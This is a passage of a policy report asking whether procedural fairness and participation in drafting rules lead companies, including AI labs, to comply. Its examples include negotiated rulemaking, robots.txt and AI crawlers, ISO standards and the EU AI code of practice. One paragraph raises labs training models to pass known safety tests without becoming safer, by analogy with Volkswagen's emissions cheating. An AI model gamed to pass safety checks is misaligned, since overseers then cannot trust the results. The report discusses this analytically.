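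Fear of punishment did not predict improvement. The researchers measured it by combining directors' estimates of the likelihood and severity of five penalties, including the loss of government funding and of the home's licence. So the study supports the deterrence account no more than it supports a general effect of fairness.

An AI regulator could give labs similar control by showing them its draft findings and considering their replies before it publishes. But the nursing homes in this study were small organisations, where the person who met the inspectors also ran the home. Directors also mostly had good relations with inspectors, and few doubted the inspectors' impartiality. Makkai and Braithwaite suggest that other aspects of fairness might matter more where companies are less satisfied with their regulator.

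### Environmental managers and contact with regulators

Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, tested the theory on American business professionals with environmental responsibilities. In late 2008 and early 2009, they wrote to 7,292 people, of whom 717 logged into the survey. Each read up to three short stories about a manager and estimated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that they would act as the manager did. Three of the possible stories involved breaking a rule, and two involved doing more than the law required.

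The researchers also asked about general beliefs, such as whether regulators should let people defend their behaviour and whether people should obey a law they think is wrong.

| What the manager in the story does | Beliefs about fair procedure or legitimacy that significantly predicted the answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores an environmental agency's order to comply | People who believed in obeying the law, or in freedom from government intervention without blameworthy conduct, were less likely to do this |
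| Mislabels hazardous waste | None |
| Releases a toxic substance far above the legal limit | None |
| Keeps pollution 40% below the required level | None |
| Adds security around toxic chemicals | People who valued a chance to defend themselves were more likely to do this |

Rorie and colleagues suggest that the first and last cases stand out because they involve direct dealings with government agencies. They think fairness and legitimacy affect managers' decisions mainly when there is such contact.

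The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results and did not vary the amount of contact in the stories. The pattern could also be due to chance. They tested four beliefs about fair procedure against each of five stories, for a total of 20 comparisons. Two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one on average.

A more basic limitation is that the survey cannot show that fair regulators get more compliance. It measured how much people valued fair procedure, not whether any regulator had treated them fairly, and it recorded only what they said they would do in a hypothetical situation.

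Instructions from a supervisor, which the researchers did vary at random, had a clearer effect. People were more likely to say they would ignore the agency's order or mislabel waste if the manager in the story was following a supervisor's request. They were also more likely to say they would do more than the law required if a supervisor asked. This supports the concern about loyal employees. A regulator that wins over a lab's engineers may achieve little if their manager tells them to skip a test.

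### How companies and regulators negotiate rules

The nursing home inspectors were applying existing standards. Some U.S. agencies have also let companies help write the rules, through a process called negotiated rulemaking.

An American agency normally writes a draft rule, publishes it for comment and issues a final version. Companies may have little chance to discuss the draft with their opponents, so they tend to submit defensive comments and prepare for a lawsuit. Negotiated rulemaking adds a stage before the draft. According to *Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014), Schuck first proposed the approach in 1979, and the lawyer Philip Harter turned it into a practical procedure in 1982. Harter argued that a rule the affected groups developed and supported would have a political legitimacy that other rules arguably lack.

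The aviation regulator was the first to try it, in 1983, for rules on airline pilots' working hours. Congress passed a law setting out the procedure in 1990. It works as follows:

1. The agency considers whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable groups, whether a committee could represent them fairly, and whether they are likely to agree.
2. It publishes a list of proposed committee members. People who think the list leaves out their interests can apply to join or nominate someone else.
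3. The committee meets in public, usually with a neutral person in the chair. It normally has no more than 25 members, at least one of whom represents the agency.
4. Members try to agree on a text. Agreement must be unanimous unless they unanimously choose a looser test.
5. The agency usually publishes the agreed text as its draft rule, takes comments from the public and issues the final rule.

The agency can change or drop the text the committee agrees on, and members can still oppose the rule in court. But members have more influence than people who send in comments, because any one member can normally block an agreement. The process therefore falls somewhere between the hearings and the votes in the experiments on having a say.

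Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected it to improve compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), a briefing for members of Congress, lists "higher compliance rates" among the claimed benefits, along with faster rulemaking and fewer lawsuits. Researchers mostly studied speed and lawsuits, which are easier to measure than compliance.

Agencies have seldom used negotiated rulemaking. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) counted 35 rules completed this way in 13 years, while the federal government issued more than 3,000 rules a year through the ordinary process.

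### Lawsuits over negotiated rules

Coglianese checked whether negotiation had kept rules out of court at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used it most. Companies or other groups had challenged six of the agency's 12 completed negotiated rules (50%), compared with 26% of all rules it issued between 1987 and 1991 and 35% of its significant rules under two major laws between 1980 and 1991.

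Before this study, officials and scholars widely repeated that 80% of the EPA's rules ended up in court. Coglianese found that the figure wasn't based on any systematic analysis. Negotiation had looked successful partly because people were comparing it with a litigation rate much higher than the real one.

Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each negotiated rule had the same 35% chance of a court challenge as other significant rules, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about 21% of the time. But the result does count against more optimistic claims, such as a government review's figure of 20% for negotiated rules. If that were the true rate, six or more would be challenged only about 2% of the time.

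The individual cases show several ways in which an agreement can fail to prevent a dispute:

- An asbestos industry group signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools and then sued, partly because the final rule did not define a safe level of exposure.
- Chemical companies helped to negotiate a rule on leaks from equipment. They later challenged parts of it, including requirements for compressors that they had overlooked during the talks.
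- Furniture makers and environmental groups agreed to list extra chemicals that might be hazardous. Three chemical trade associations that had not been in the talks sued over the list.
- Oil companies challenged a rule on cleaner petrol, although one report had called the agreement behind it nearly immune to lawsuits. An association of tanker truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, also sued over its members' liability for the fuel they carried.

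*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports Harter's main objections to Coglianese's conclusions. Coglianese had found that negotiation saved almost no time in making a rule. Harter argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates, and that the correct ones showed negotiation cutting the time by about 32%. Harter also said that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed. If so, the lawsuits may show only that companies object when an agency departs from an agreement.

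In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) replied that Harter had disregarded basic standards of empirical research and had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better. The furniture case also weakens Harter's second objection, because the associations sued over a list that the committee itself had accepted. The objection has some merit in other cases, since Coglianese acknowledged in his original article that participants sued when they thought the final rule was inconsistent with the agreement. For example, the water suppliers' association helped negotiate drinking water rules but sued over monitoring requirements that it said had not been in the draft.

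A regulator that invites labs to negotiate might therefore do harm if it later rewrites the text without explaining why. But it may need to change the text if public comments reveal a problem that the negotiators missed.

### What participants thought of negotiation

Freeman and Langbein argue that speed and lawsuits are the wrong tests. They rely on research by Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, which the EPA supported. Kerwin and Langbein interviewed more than 100 people involved in eight negotiated EPA rules. They then asked the same questions of people involved in six ordinary rules, which they had chosen to be as similar as possible to the negotiated ones.

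| Answer | Negotiated rules | Ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learned about technical matters, the issues or other groups' positions | 62% | 17% |
| Learned nothing new | 0% | Nearly 20% |
| Said the EPA encouraged them to take part | 65% | 33% |
| Mentioned compliance or implementation as an issue to settle | 58% | 39% |

People involved in negotiated rules also rated the process and the final rule more highly, even after the researchers accounted for how much each person thought the rule would benefit their own organisation. Lawsuits were about equally common for both kinds of rule, which suggests that negotiation neither prevented nor caused them.

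Freeman and Langbein call the extra satisfaction a "legitimacy benefit", but they define legitimacy as how acceptable a rule is to the people who helped develop it. That differs from believing that the agency has a right to be obeyed, and it leaves out people who were not in the talks. A company's negotiator may be satisfied with a rule that the staff who must carry it out have never discussed. Those staff resemble the second generation in the Bonn voting experiment, who did not contribute more under a rule just because their predecessors had chosen it.

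The higher ratings could also have come from the effort involved, since people who spend months on a negotiation may persuade themselves that it was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein accept this possibility but consider it largely irrelevant because the participants were more satisfied either way. It could matter a good deal for compliance, however, because such enthusiasm might fade once the company has to pay for new equipment.

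What regulators learn from consultation may be a better reason to expect compliance. Negotiators more often discussed how companies would carry out the rule, and may have spotted requirements that would not work in practice. Engineers from several labs could warn a regulator that a proposed test gives unreliable results. If the regulator fixed the test, more labs might use it properly, even if their opinion of the regulator didn't improve.

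Some participants benefited less than others. Small business representatives rated the process 2.5 points lower on an 11-point scale than EPA staff did, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Large businesses reported spending an average of $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, compared with $2,260 for state governments, but the figures varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Kerwin and Langbein found that smaller groups were just as disadvantaged in ordinary rulemaking.

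### Evidence on compliance itself

Lawsuits and satisfaction are not reliable measures of compliance, because a company may carefully follow a rule while challenging it in court, or accept a rule without complaint because it expects nobody to check. Many lawsuits over EPA rules are also a form of bargaining. Judges decided only 29% of the 1979–1990 cases that Coglianese examined, and the parties voluntarily dropped 47%, often after further talks with the agency. Coglianese mentions increased compliance as another possible goal of negotiation, but notes that it may be hard to measure.

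To measure whether negotiating rules with companies improves compliance, researchers would need to compare how often companies broke negotiated rules with how often they broke similar rules made in the ordinary way. They would also have to account for a selection effect, because agencies are supposed to negotiate only where agreement is likely. Companies might follow those rules more closely even if the agency had written them alone.

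In a field experiment in Vietnam, published in 2019, Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig gave randomly chosen firms the chance to comment on a draft regulation and later examined whether firms were following it. Those given the chance complied better, even though they had no veto over the rule. This is more direct evidence that consultation improves compliance than anything in the American research. However, an invitation to comment may mean more to a small firm that officials usually ignore than to a lab whose staff already meet officials regularly.

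### How AI labs differ from other regulated companies

Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so negotiation is more practical. A committee of 25 could include all of them and still have room for independent researchers, users and smaller developers. The EU took a step in this direction when it held workshops for AI providers while drafting its code of practice.

A small group can also reach an agreement that suits its members but harms people outside it. Critics of negotiated rulemaking argue that it replaces an agency's pursuit of the public interest with a bargain between private interests. With AI, those left out could include businesses that build products on a lab's models. They might be held liable for faults they can't detect, much as the tanker companies were for fuel they only transported. Labs might consider such a process very fair even if everyone else considered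 it illegitimate.

Labs are also likely to have frequent contact with their regulators. Rorie and colleagues describe how environmental regulators and companies depend on each other, because officials explain complicated rules and companies explain their own technology. This dependence is probably stronger in AI, where labs hold much of the relevant knowledge. Regular contact gives officials many chances to listen, give credit for good work and explain their decisions. If the nursing home findings apply to labs, listening and giving credit should improve compliance. But a regulator that relies on labs for information may come to see the risks as the labs do.

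Competition may be the biggest obstacle to compliance. Rorie and colleagues cite a study of Oregon companies in which competitive pressure and the cost of environmental measures influenced both whether companies broke the rules and whether they did more than the law required. A manager at an AI lab may respect the regulator and still release a model early for fear of losing customers to a rival.

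Fair enforcement could reduce that pressure. Other research that Rorie and colleagues review suggests that penalties reassure law-abiding companies that their competitors can't gain an advantage by cheating. A lab might accept a long delay for testing if it were confident that every other lab faced the same one. Consistent treatment would then improve compliance by protecting the lab's business, even if nobody there felt a duty to obey.

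Competition also gives companies a reason to pass a test without meeting its purpose. Volkswagen installed software that let some of its diesel cars pass emissions tests while producing up to 40 times the permitted pollution on the road. A lab could similarly train a model to do well on a known safety test without making the model safer. Consulting labs about the tests could therefore improve the rule but also make it easier to evade. A regulator could reduce this risk by negotiating what the tests measure and how it will use the results, while keeping the exact questions secret.

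## Do openly developed technical standards get followed?

A technical standard is a published set of requirements or methods, such as a format for data or a procedure for managing risks. Companies usually help write the standards they use, often with more influence than they would have in a public consultation or negotiated rulemaking. Most standards are also voluntary, so if having a say makes companies follow rules, the effect should appear here.

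Compliance with openly developed standards is easy to overestimate because people measure it in different ways. Adoption means that a company says it uses a standard, and certification means that an outside auditor has confirmed it. Conduct is what the company then does, such as how much it pollutes or how thoroughly it tests an AI model. Figures on adoption and certification are much more common than figures on conduct.

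### How standards bodies reach consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues. Its usual process has five stages:

1. A member proposes a standard, and the relevant committee votes on whether to start work.
2. Experts nominated by the national bodies write drafts, and the committee comments on them.
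3. All national bodies can vote and comment on the resulting draft over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. The committee answers the comments. If it makes technical changes, a final ballot follows.
5. A national body that objects to how the committee handled the work can appeal.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, works more loosely. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and people take part as individuals. A group's chairs judge whether it has reached "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. Rough consensus means that the group has dealt with the serious objections, even if some people remain unhappy. The chairs then issue a last call for comments before senior members review the text. Participants can appeal here too.

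Helping to develop a standard could make a company more likely to adopt it, for the same reasons as in negotiated rulemaking. The company can get unworkable requirements fixed, learn what the text means and come to feel committed to the result. But it may also adopt the standard because it removed everything that would cost it money, in which case many companies would adopt the standard but few would change what they do.

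### Robots.txt and AI crawlers

Robots.txt is a small file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, should not fetch. According to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), Martijn Koster, then at the software company Nexor, proposed it in February 1994 after crawlers had overloaded servers. Members of a mailing list agreed on it that June, in a text that described the arrangement as "not enforced by anybody".

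Google and Koster took the robots.txt convention to the IETF in 2019. Koster and three Google employees wrote the formal standard, which was published in 2022. It added details such as what a crawler should do when the file is unavailable, but it kept the 1994 rules, and compliance remained voluntary. About half a billion websites already relied on the convention by then, so its adoption owed little to formal approval.

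AI companies had no part in the 1994 agreement on robots.txt, but many site owners now use it to refuse AI crawlers. According to Rijo, 35.7% of the 1,000 largest websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler by August 2024, up from 5% when OpenAI introduced the crawler a year earlier.

Whether AI companies comply with robots.txt depends partly on why they want a page. Patringenaru, writing for the University of California, San Diego, reports that researchers there found that most AI crawlers run by big companies respect robots.txt, but most crawlers for AI assistants do not. An assistant's crawler, often called a fetcher, retrieves a page when someone asks a question that the page might answer.

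Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested fetchers between September and November 2026 by asking AI services about pages on websites the researchers controlled. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. OpenAI's never requested the file, and the researchers could trace no such request to xAI's, which identifies itself as an ordinary browser. Both test sites allowed all crawlers, so none of the fetchers violated a restriction, but a fetcher that never reads robots.txt can hardly follow its rules unless it learns them some other way.

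OpenAI argues that robots.txt may not apply to fetches that a person starts. PPC Land (2026) reports that Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own fetchers, while Anthropic says all its bots respect the file. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the rule covers, which participants in the 1994 mailing list could not have settled for AI assistants.

TollBit and Known Agents, two companies that track bots, give very different impressions of overall compliance. TollBit sells content licences and publishes *State of the AI Bots* (2025), while Known Agents sells bot-monitoring tools and publishes *The Agentic Web Index*. Digiday and PPC Land reported some of TollBit's later figures.

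| Source | Traffic covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TollBit | AI bot requests, second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% bypassed robots.txt |
| Digiday, citing TollBit | AI bot scrapes, fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% bypassed explicit robots.txt permissions |
| PPC Land, citing TollBit | AI page fetchers on European sites, first half of 2026 | About 15% reached disallowed pages |
| Known Agents | Bots of all kinds on more than 5,000 websites, 2026 | Followed the rules 98.5% of the time |

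These figures do not show a trend, because they cover different bots and websites, and press accounts of the 30% figure vary. Known Agents includes search engines and other bots unrelated to AI. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator says the rule doesn't apply. A bot that few websites name will show few violations, however it behaves.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that 0.15% of roughly 1 billion requests by four companies' crawlers were for robots.txt. This low percentage does not show that the companies ignored the file, because a compliant crawler may read it once and then fetch thousands of pages.

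The perceived legitimacy of a rule does not easily explain why training crawlers and fetchers differ in compliance. OpenAI says it honours robots.txt for its search crawler but not necessarily for its fetcher, although both encounter the same kind of file from the same website owners. What a company loses by complying may be a better explanation. Skipping one page barely affects a large collection, but refusing to open a page can disappoint a customer who is waiting for an answer.

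Website owners have started to rely instead on technical barriers, which do not depend on voluntary compliance. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that 62% of sites that disallowed an AI fetcher in robots.txt still served it pages, which left compliance up to the fetcher's operator. It also found that 88% of refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow the fetcher they refused. Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, now blocks AI training crawlers and fetchers by default on pages with advertisements, for domains that joined on or after September 15, 2026.

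### The dispute over AI preference signals

Robots.txt controls whether a crawler may fetch a page, but not what its operator may do with the text. In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to fill this gap. The group planned to finish by September 2025.

Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reports that the working group's chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus at a meeting in July. But when they issued the last call in September, several participants raised fundamental objections. According to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the main objection was that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a website that refused all AI might unintentionally refuse search as well.

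After the failed call, the group was "back to square one", with new targets for August 2026, according to notes published by the IETF. It tried to narrow the task by removing disputed terms. In March 2026, minutes recorded progress at special meetings but little in between (IETF, 2026). The companion draft on how to attach preferences to web pages had expired by the summer, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

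The main draft, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, was in its ninth version by September. It lets a website allow or disallow three uses:

- AI training covers using a page to change a generative model's learned parameters.
- AI use covers giving a page to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied the page directly.
- Search covers selecting pages and sending people to them, with links and excerpts but no AI-written summaries.

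Keller and Thomson warn that their draft does not reflect the group's consensus. They also let companies decide whether to follow a website's preferences.

On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal, which lets a website refuse all AI training with one entry in robots.txt. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support at about the same time. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) points out that the proposal has no formal standing, since anyone can submit such a draft and people submit more than 1,000 a year. It could still become the standard in practice if these four companies use it.

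The speed of this support fits poorly with the idea that open drafting leads to adoption. According to Cooper, OpenAI had contributed little to the working group, yet it promised to honour Kelley's proposal before the group had finished its own drafts. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, called the companies' early backing "the antithesis" of the standards process. Meta has made no commitment.

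Supporters could reply that Kelley's proposal uses the definition of AI training that the working group helped to develop. The proposal is also easier for existing crawlers to read than the group's method. But it does not cover search or the use of pages to answer questions, which companies and publishers disagree about most. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive adds that the four companies have not promised to avoid buying content that others have scraped. They may have agreed quickly because the proposal requires relatively little of them.

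The economist Timothy Simcoe found in 2012 that the IETF took longer to agree on standards as the internet became commercially important. AI preferences involve even more money, so regulators should probably not expect open negotiation to produce a rule quickly.

### Do Not Track

Negotiation over a standard can fail altogether, as it did with an earlier web standard, Do Not Track. This was a signal that a browser could send to ask websites not to follow a person's activity across the web. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, opened a working group to define it. Browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates all took part.

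Privacy advocates wanted the Do Not Track signal to make companies collect less data, while many advertisers would only agree to stop using the data to choose advertisements. Then Microsoft announced in 2012 that its next browser would switch the signal on by default. Advertisers argued that a signal sent by default didn't express the user's choice. Roy Fielding, one of the standard's editors, wrote a change to the widely used Apache web server that made it ignore the signal from Microsoft's browser.

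The main American advertising alliance left the talks on Do Not Track, a browser signal for opting out of tracking, in September 2013. Yahoo, which had supported the signal, stopped honouring it in 2014. The working group developing the standard closed in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

All sides had plenty of opportunity to speak, but advertisers still had little reason to give up valuable data. The case shows that letting every side speak cannot be relied on to overcome a large conflict of interest. It is not a clean test of whether people follow rules they helped to write, because the group never finished a rule that everyone accepted.

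The argument about defaults could return with AI. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined lists of Czech and Slovak websites and found that one platform's default setting produced about three-quarters of the opt-outs from AI training. AI companies could claim, as advertisers did, that these opt-outs do not express the website owners' wishes. Owners could answer that they kept the default because they agree with it.

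Global Privacy Control, a signal similar to Do Not Track, fared differently once the law supported it. A group of publishers, browser makers and researchers launched it in 2020 to let people tell websites not to sell or share their data. California treats the signal as a valid legal request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, one of which was that it had ignored the signal. One settlement doesn't show how many companies comply, but it gives them a reason to comply that they never had with Do Not Track.

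### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

Researchers know more about how environmental programmes affect conduct, because American factories must report many of their emissions to the government. Andrew King and Michael Lenox used these reports in a 2000 study of Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that the main American chemical trade association adopted after the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Members had to commit to the codes, but at the time the association did not require outside audits or expel companies that fell short.

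King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Members' plants improved more slowly than non-members' plants. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in 2013 with a method designed to account for which companies chose to join. They estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

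However, a companion study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced industrial accidents. An accident can stop production and injure a company's own staff, so members may have followed the safety codes to protect their business. AI labs could likewise adopt a broad safety standard but follow mainly the parts that also serve their own interests.

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, has a stronger check. The standard requires a company to set environmental goals, train its staff and review its progress, but it does not set limits on pollution. Companies that want a certificate must pass an outside audit, and they can lose the certificate if later audits find serious failings.

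Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared certified and uncertified American plants in two studies published in 2005. In the first, of about 3,700 plants, certified plants complied better with government air pollution rules. In the second, of more than 3,000 plants, they reduced their emissions more. Both studies used statistical models to account for the possibility that better-run plants were more likely to seek certification, but such models cannot remove every hidden difference.

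Potoski and Prakash call ISO 14001 a "weak sword" programme because it requires outside audits but does not make companies publish the results. Even this may be better than Responsible Care in its early years, when it required neither. But the two programmes also differed in their members and requirements, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of audits. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found in 2011 that certified plants which implemented ISO 14001 poorly did no better environmentally than uncertified ones.

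Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested audits more directly in a field experiment, published in 2013, on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

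Independent auditing was enough to change the plants' conduct, even though both groups faced the same pollution limits and no plant gained a greater say in setting them.

### AI management standards and certification

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies the approach of ISO 14001 to AI by requiring an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and keep improving its procedures. The standard does not set a maximum level of risk or name a test that every model must pass.

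Some large companies obtained certificates quickly. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Business customers often ask suppliers for proof that they manage risks, so a certificate can help a supplier win contracts even if nobody who works there thinks the standard has special authority.

A certificate shows that an auditor found the required procedures in the part of the business the company submitted for review. It does not show that a particular model is safe, or that managers will delay a release after a bad test result. The company normally chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's ordinary system. In 2025, ISO added requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems, but requiring auditors to be competent does not remove their financial conflict of interest.

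European standards for AI carry more legal weight. The EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the EU recognises a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method must show that the method meets them. This gives companies a strong reason to adopt the standards, whatever they think of the drafting process.

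In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten topics, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on standards that had passed an earlier ballot. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. This gave companies more time to comply, though the delay may not have been deliberate.

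In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that just over half of the joint European committee's members worked for companies or consultancies, while fewer than one in ten represented civil society. Technical work needs people who build AI systems, and national standards bodies cast the formal votes. But attending meetings for years is expensive, which favours organisations that can pay staff to take part.

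No published study appears to have compared how AI companies behaved before and after they adopted ISO/IEC 42001, or how certified and uncertified companies behave. Potoski and Prakash could make such a comparison for ISO 14001 because the US government kept records of emissions and violations at thousands of plants. Researchers have no similar records for AI models, and the companies hold most of the information about how they test their models.

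## Did the EU's consultative drafting make AI companies follow its code of practice?

The EU's technical standards for AI are late, but its rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already apply. These companies must document their models, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a model acting outside human control. The AI Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can choose to sign.

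Nearly 1,000 participants helped develop the code, and most of the large Western labs signed it. However, the labs had strong legal reasons to sign almost any workable code, and outsiders can see little of what they have done since.

### How independent experts wrote the code

The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from the drafting period, sets out the procedure:

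1. In July 2024 the AI Office invited people to take part. AI companies, businesses that build on their models, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics joined.
2. The office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, each on a different topic.
3. The chairs published a draft. Participants answered a survey and could comment in meetings, or in writing within two weeks.
4. The chairs also held separate workshops for AI companies in each round.
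5. The chairs revised the draft, and the next round began.

By the European Commission's count, 13 experts led the drafting of the code and drew on more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The AI Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the final version appeared on 10 July. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, criticism of the third draft caused a pause, during which AI companies were consulted further.

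The final code contains 12 commitments in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced ones.

Unlike members of an American negotiated rulemaking committee, participants could not block the text, and nobody outside the group of chairs had a vote on it. A company could refuse to sign the code, but it still had to follow the law.

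### How fair the process was

On the four components of procedural justice, the process treated AI companies better than other participants.

| Component | AI companies | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Could comment on every draft and meet the chairs in separate workshops | Could comment on every draft, but had few chances to speak |
| Neutrality | Independent experts wrote the text | The same experts wrote the text, but companies had more access to them |
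| Respect | The Commission recognised them as the people the code was mainly for | Short deadlines were hard on those without full-time staff |
| Trustworthy motives | Some thought the drafters wanted to go further than the law | Some thought the code would serve the largest companies |

This scoring is based on what the organisers did and what critics wrote. Tyler's theory depends on how fair participants found the process, but there appears to be no published survey of their views on this.

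MediaLaws makes the fullest case against the process. Each working group had about 300 members, but only ten preselected people could speak at a meeting. The others had to use online polls, forms and questionnaires. The chairs did all the writing. Only five weeks separated the first two drafts, which favoured organisations that could assign several people to the task. Some critics also objected that not all the chairs were EU citizens or worked for European institutions.

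The European Commission justified the separate workshops by calling AI companies the code's "main addressees", and promised to keep the discussions transparent. In August 2025 it issued a formal opinion that the code took proper account of the people affected. MediaLaws argues that the opinion mostly did not address the complaints about procedure, and that such a process cannot be expected to produce lasting public trust or "robust compliance".

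The warning about public trust is more convincing than the one about compliance. The people with the strongest grounds to complain of unfair treatment were mostly campaigners, academics and members of the public, whom the code doesn't bind. The companies bound by the code had more opportunity to speak than anyone else. If having a say makes people more likely to follow rules, this imbalance should have improved the labs' compliance, even if it weakened everyone else's trust in the code.

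Companies complained too, but mainly about what the rules would require. Euronews (2025) reported concerns among technology companies, publishers and other rightsholders that the code would violate EU copyright law and restrict innovation. It also reported a letter in which the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French lab Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act to allow more time for its rules on high-risk systems. Mistral later signed the code. The letter was about a different part of the law, but the case suggests that a company can sign the code while unhappy with how the EU regulates AI.

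### Whose comments changed the text

Participants influenced the code, though it is hard to say how much each group achieved. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and campaign groups, joined all four working groups and commented on several drafts. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, it reports that most of its recommendations appear in the final code and calls the drafters' efforts to respond to feedback "impressive".

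Partnership on AI gives two examples. The final code covers a wider range of systemic risks than earlier drafts did, including risks to fundamental rights, and it requires outside evaluations of some models. AI companies did not get everything they wanted on outside evaluations. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article written before the third draft, describes them as preferring to assess their own models, while regulators and civil society groups wanted compulsory outside audits for the riskiest ones.

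They may still have been the last to influence other points, since the chairs consulted them during the pause before the final version. The chairs had also delayed the third draft by at least a month, partly to reflect comments they had received. Neither fact shows who caused a particular change, because several groups may have asked for the same change and the chairs may have decided on it anyway. Researchers could find out more by tracing requests from a sample of the 1,600 submissions through the later drafts.

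Partnership on AI got most of what it asked for, so its praise for the process may partly reflect its satisfaction with the outcome, as in the Swedish experiments.

### Which companies signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

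In April 2026, the European Commission's list had 28 names besides xAI. Over the following months, eight companies disappeared from it and one joined. The Commission did not give a reason on the list. The eight were little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, rather than large labs, and some may not have developed a model that the rules cover.

The total number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of the code's success. It fell 25% between April and September, although the code's coverage of the most advanced models did not change.

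### The refusals by Meta and xAI

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out, that it would not sign. Khayat, a French technology lawyer, calls the refusal categorical. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. At the end of July, xAI said it would sign the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an overreach.

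Both companies could have joined the same meetings and workshops as Google and OpenAI, so access to the drafting process was not enough to make every major developer sign. Both publicly objected to the code's contents, which fits the evidence that people care more about getting the outcome they want than about the procedure. But companies may not state their real reasons in public, and complaining about overreach can be a way of saying that the drafters didn't listen.

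The xAI case is more informative because the company accepted one chapter and rejected the others. The experts drafted all the chapters on the same timetable and under the same rules, so xAI's choice is easier to explain by the chapters' contents than by a general view of the process as fair or unfair. xAI may still have thought that the group drafting the copyright rules treated it worse than the groups working on safety did.

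A company can also refuse to sign the code and still comply with the AI Act. Meta remains bound by the Act, and the European Commission notes that xAI must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Either company could in principle follow the law more carefully than a signatory does.

### Legal and commercial reasons to sign

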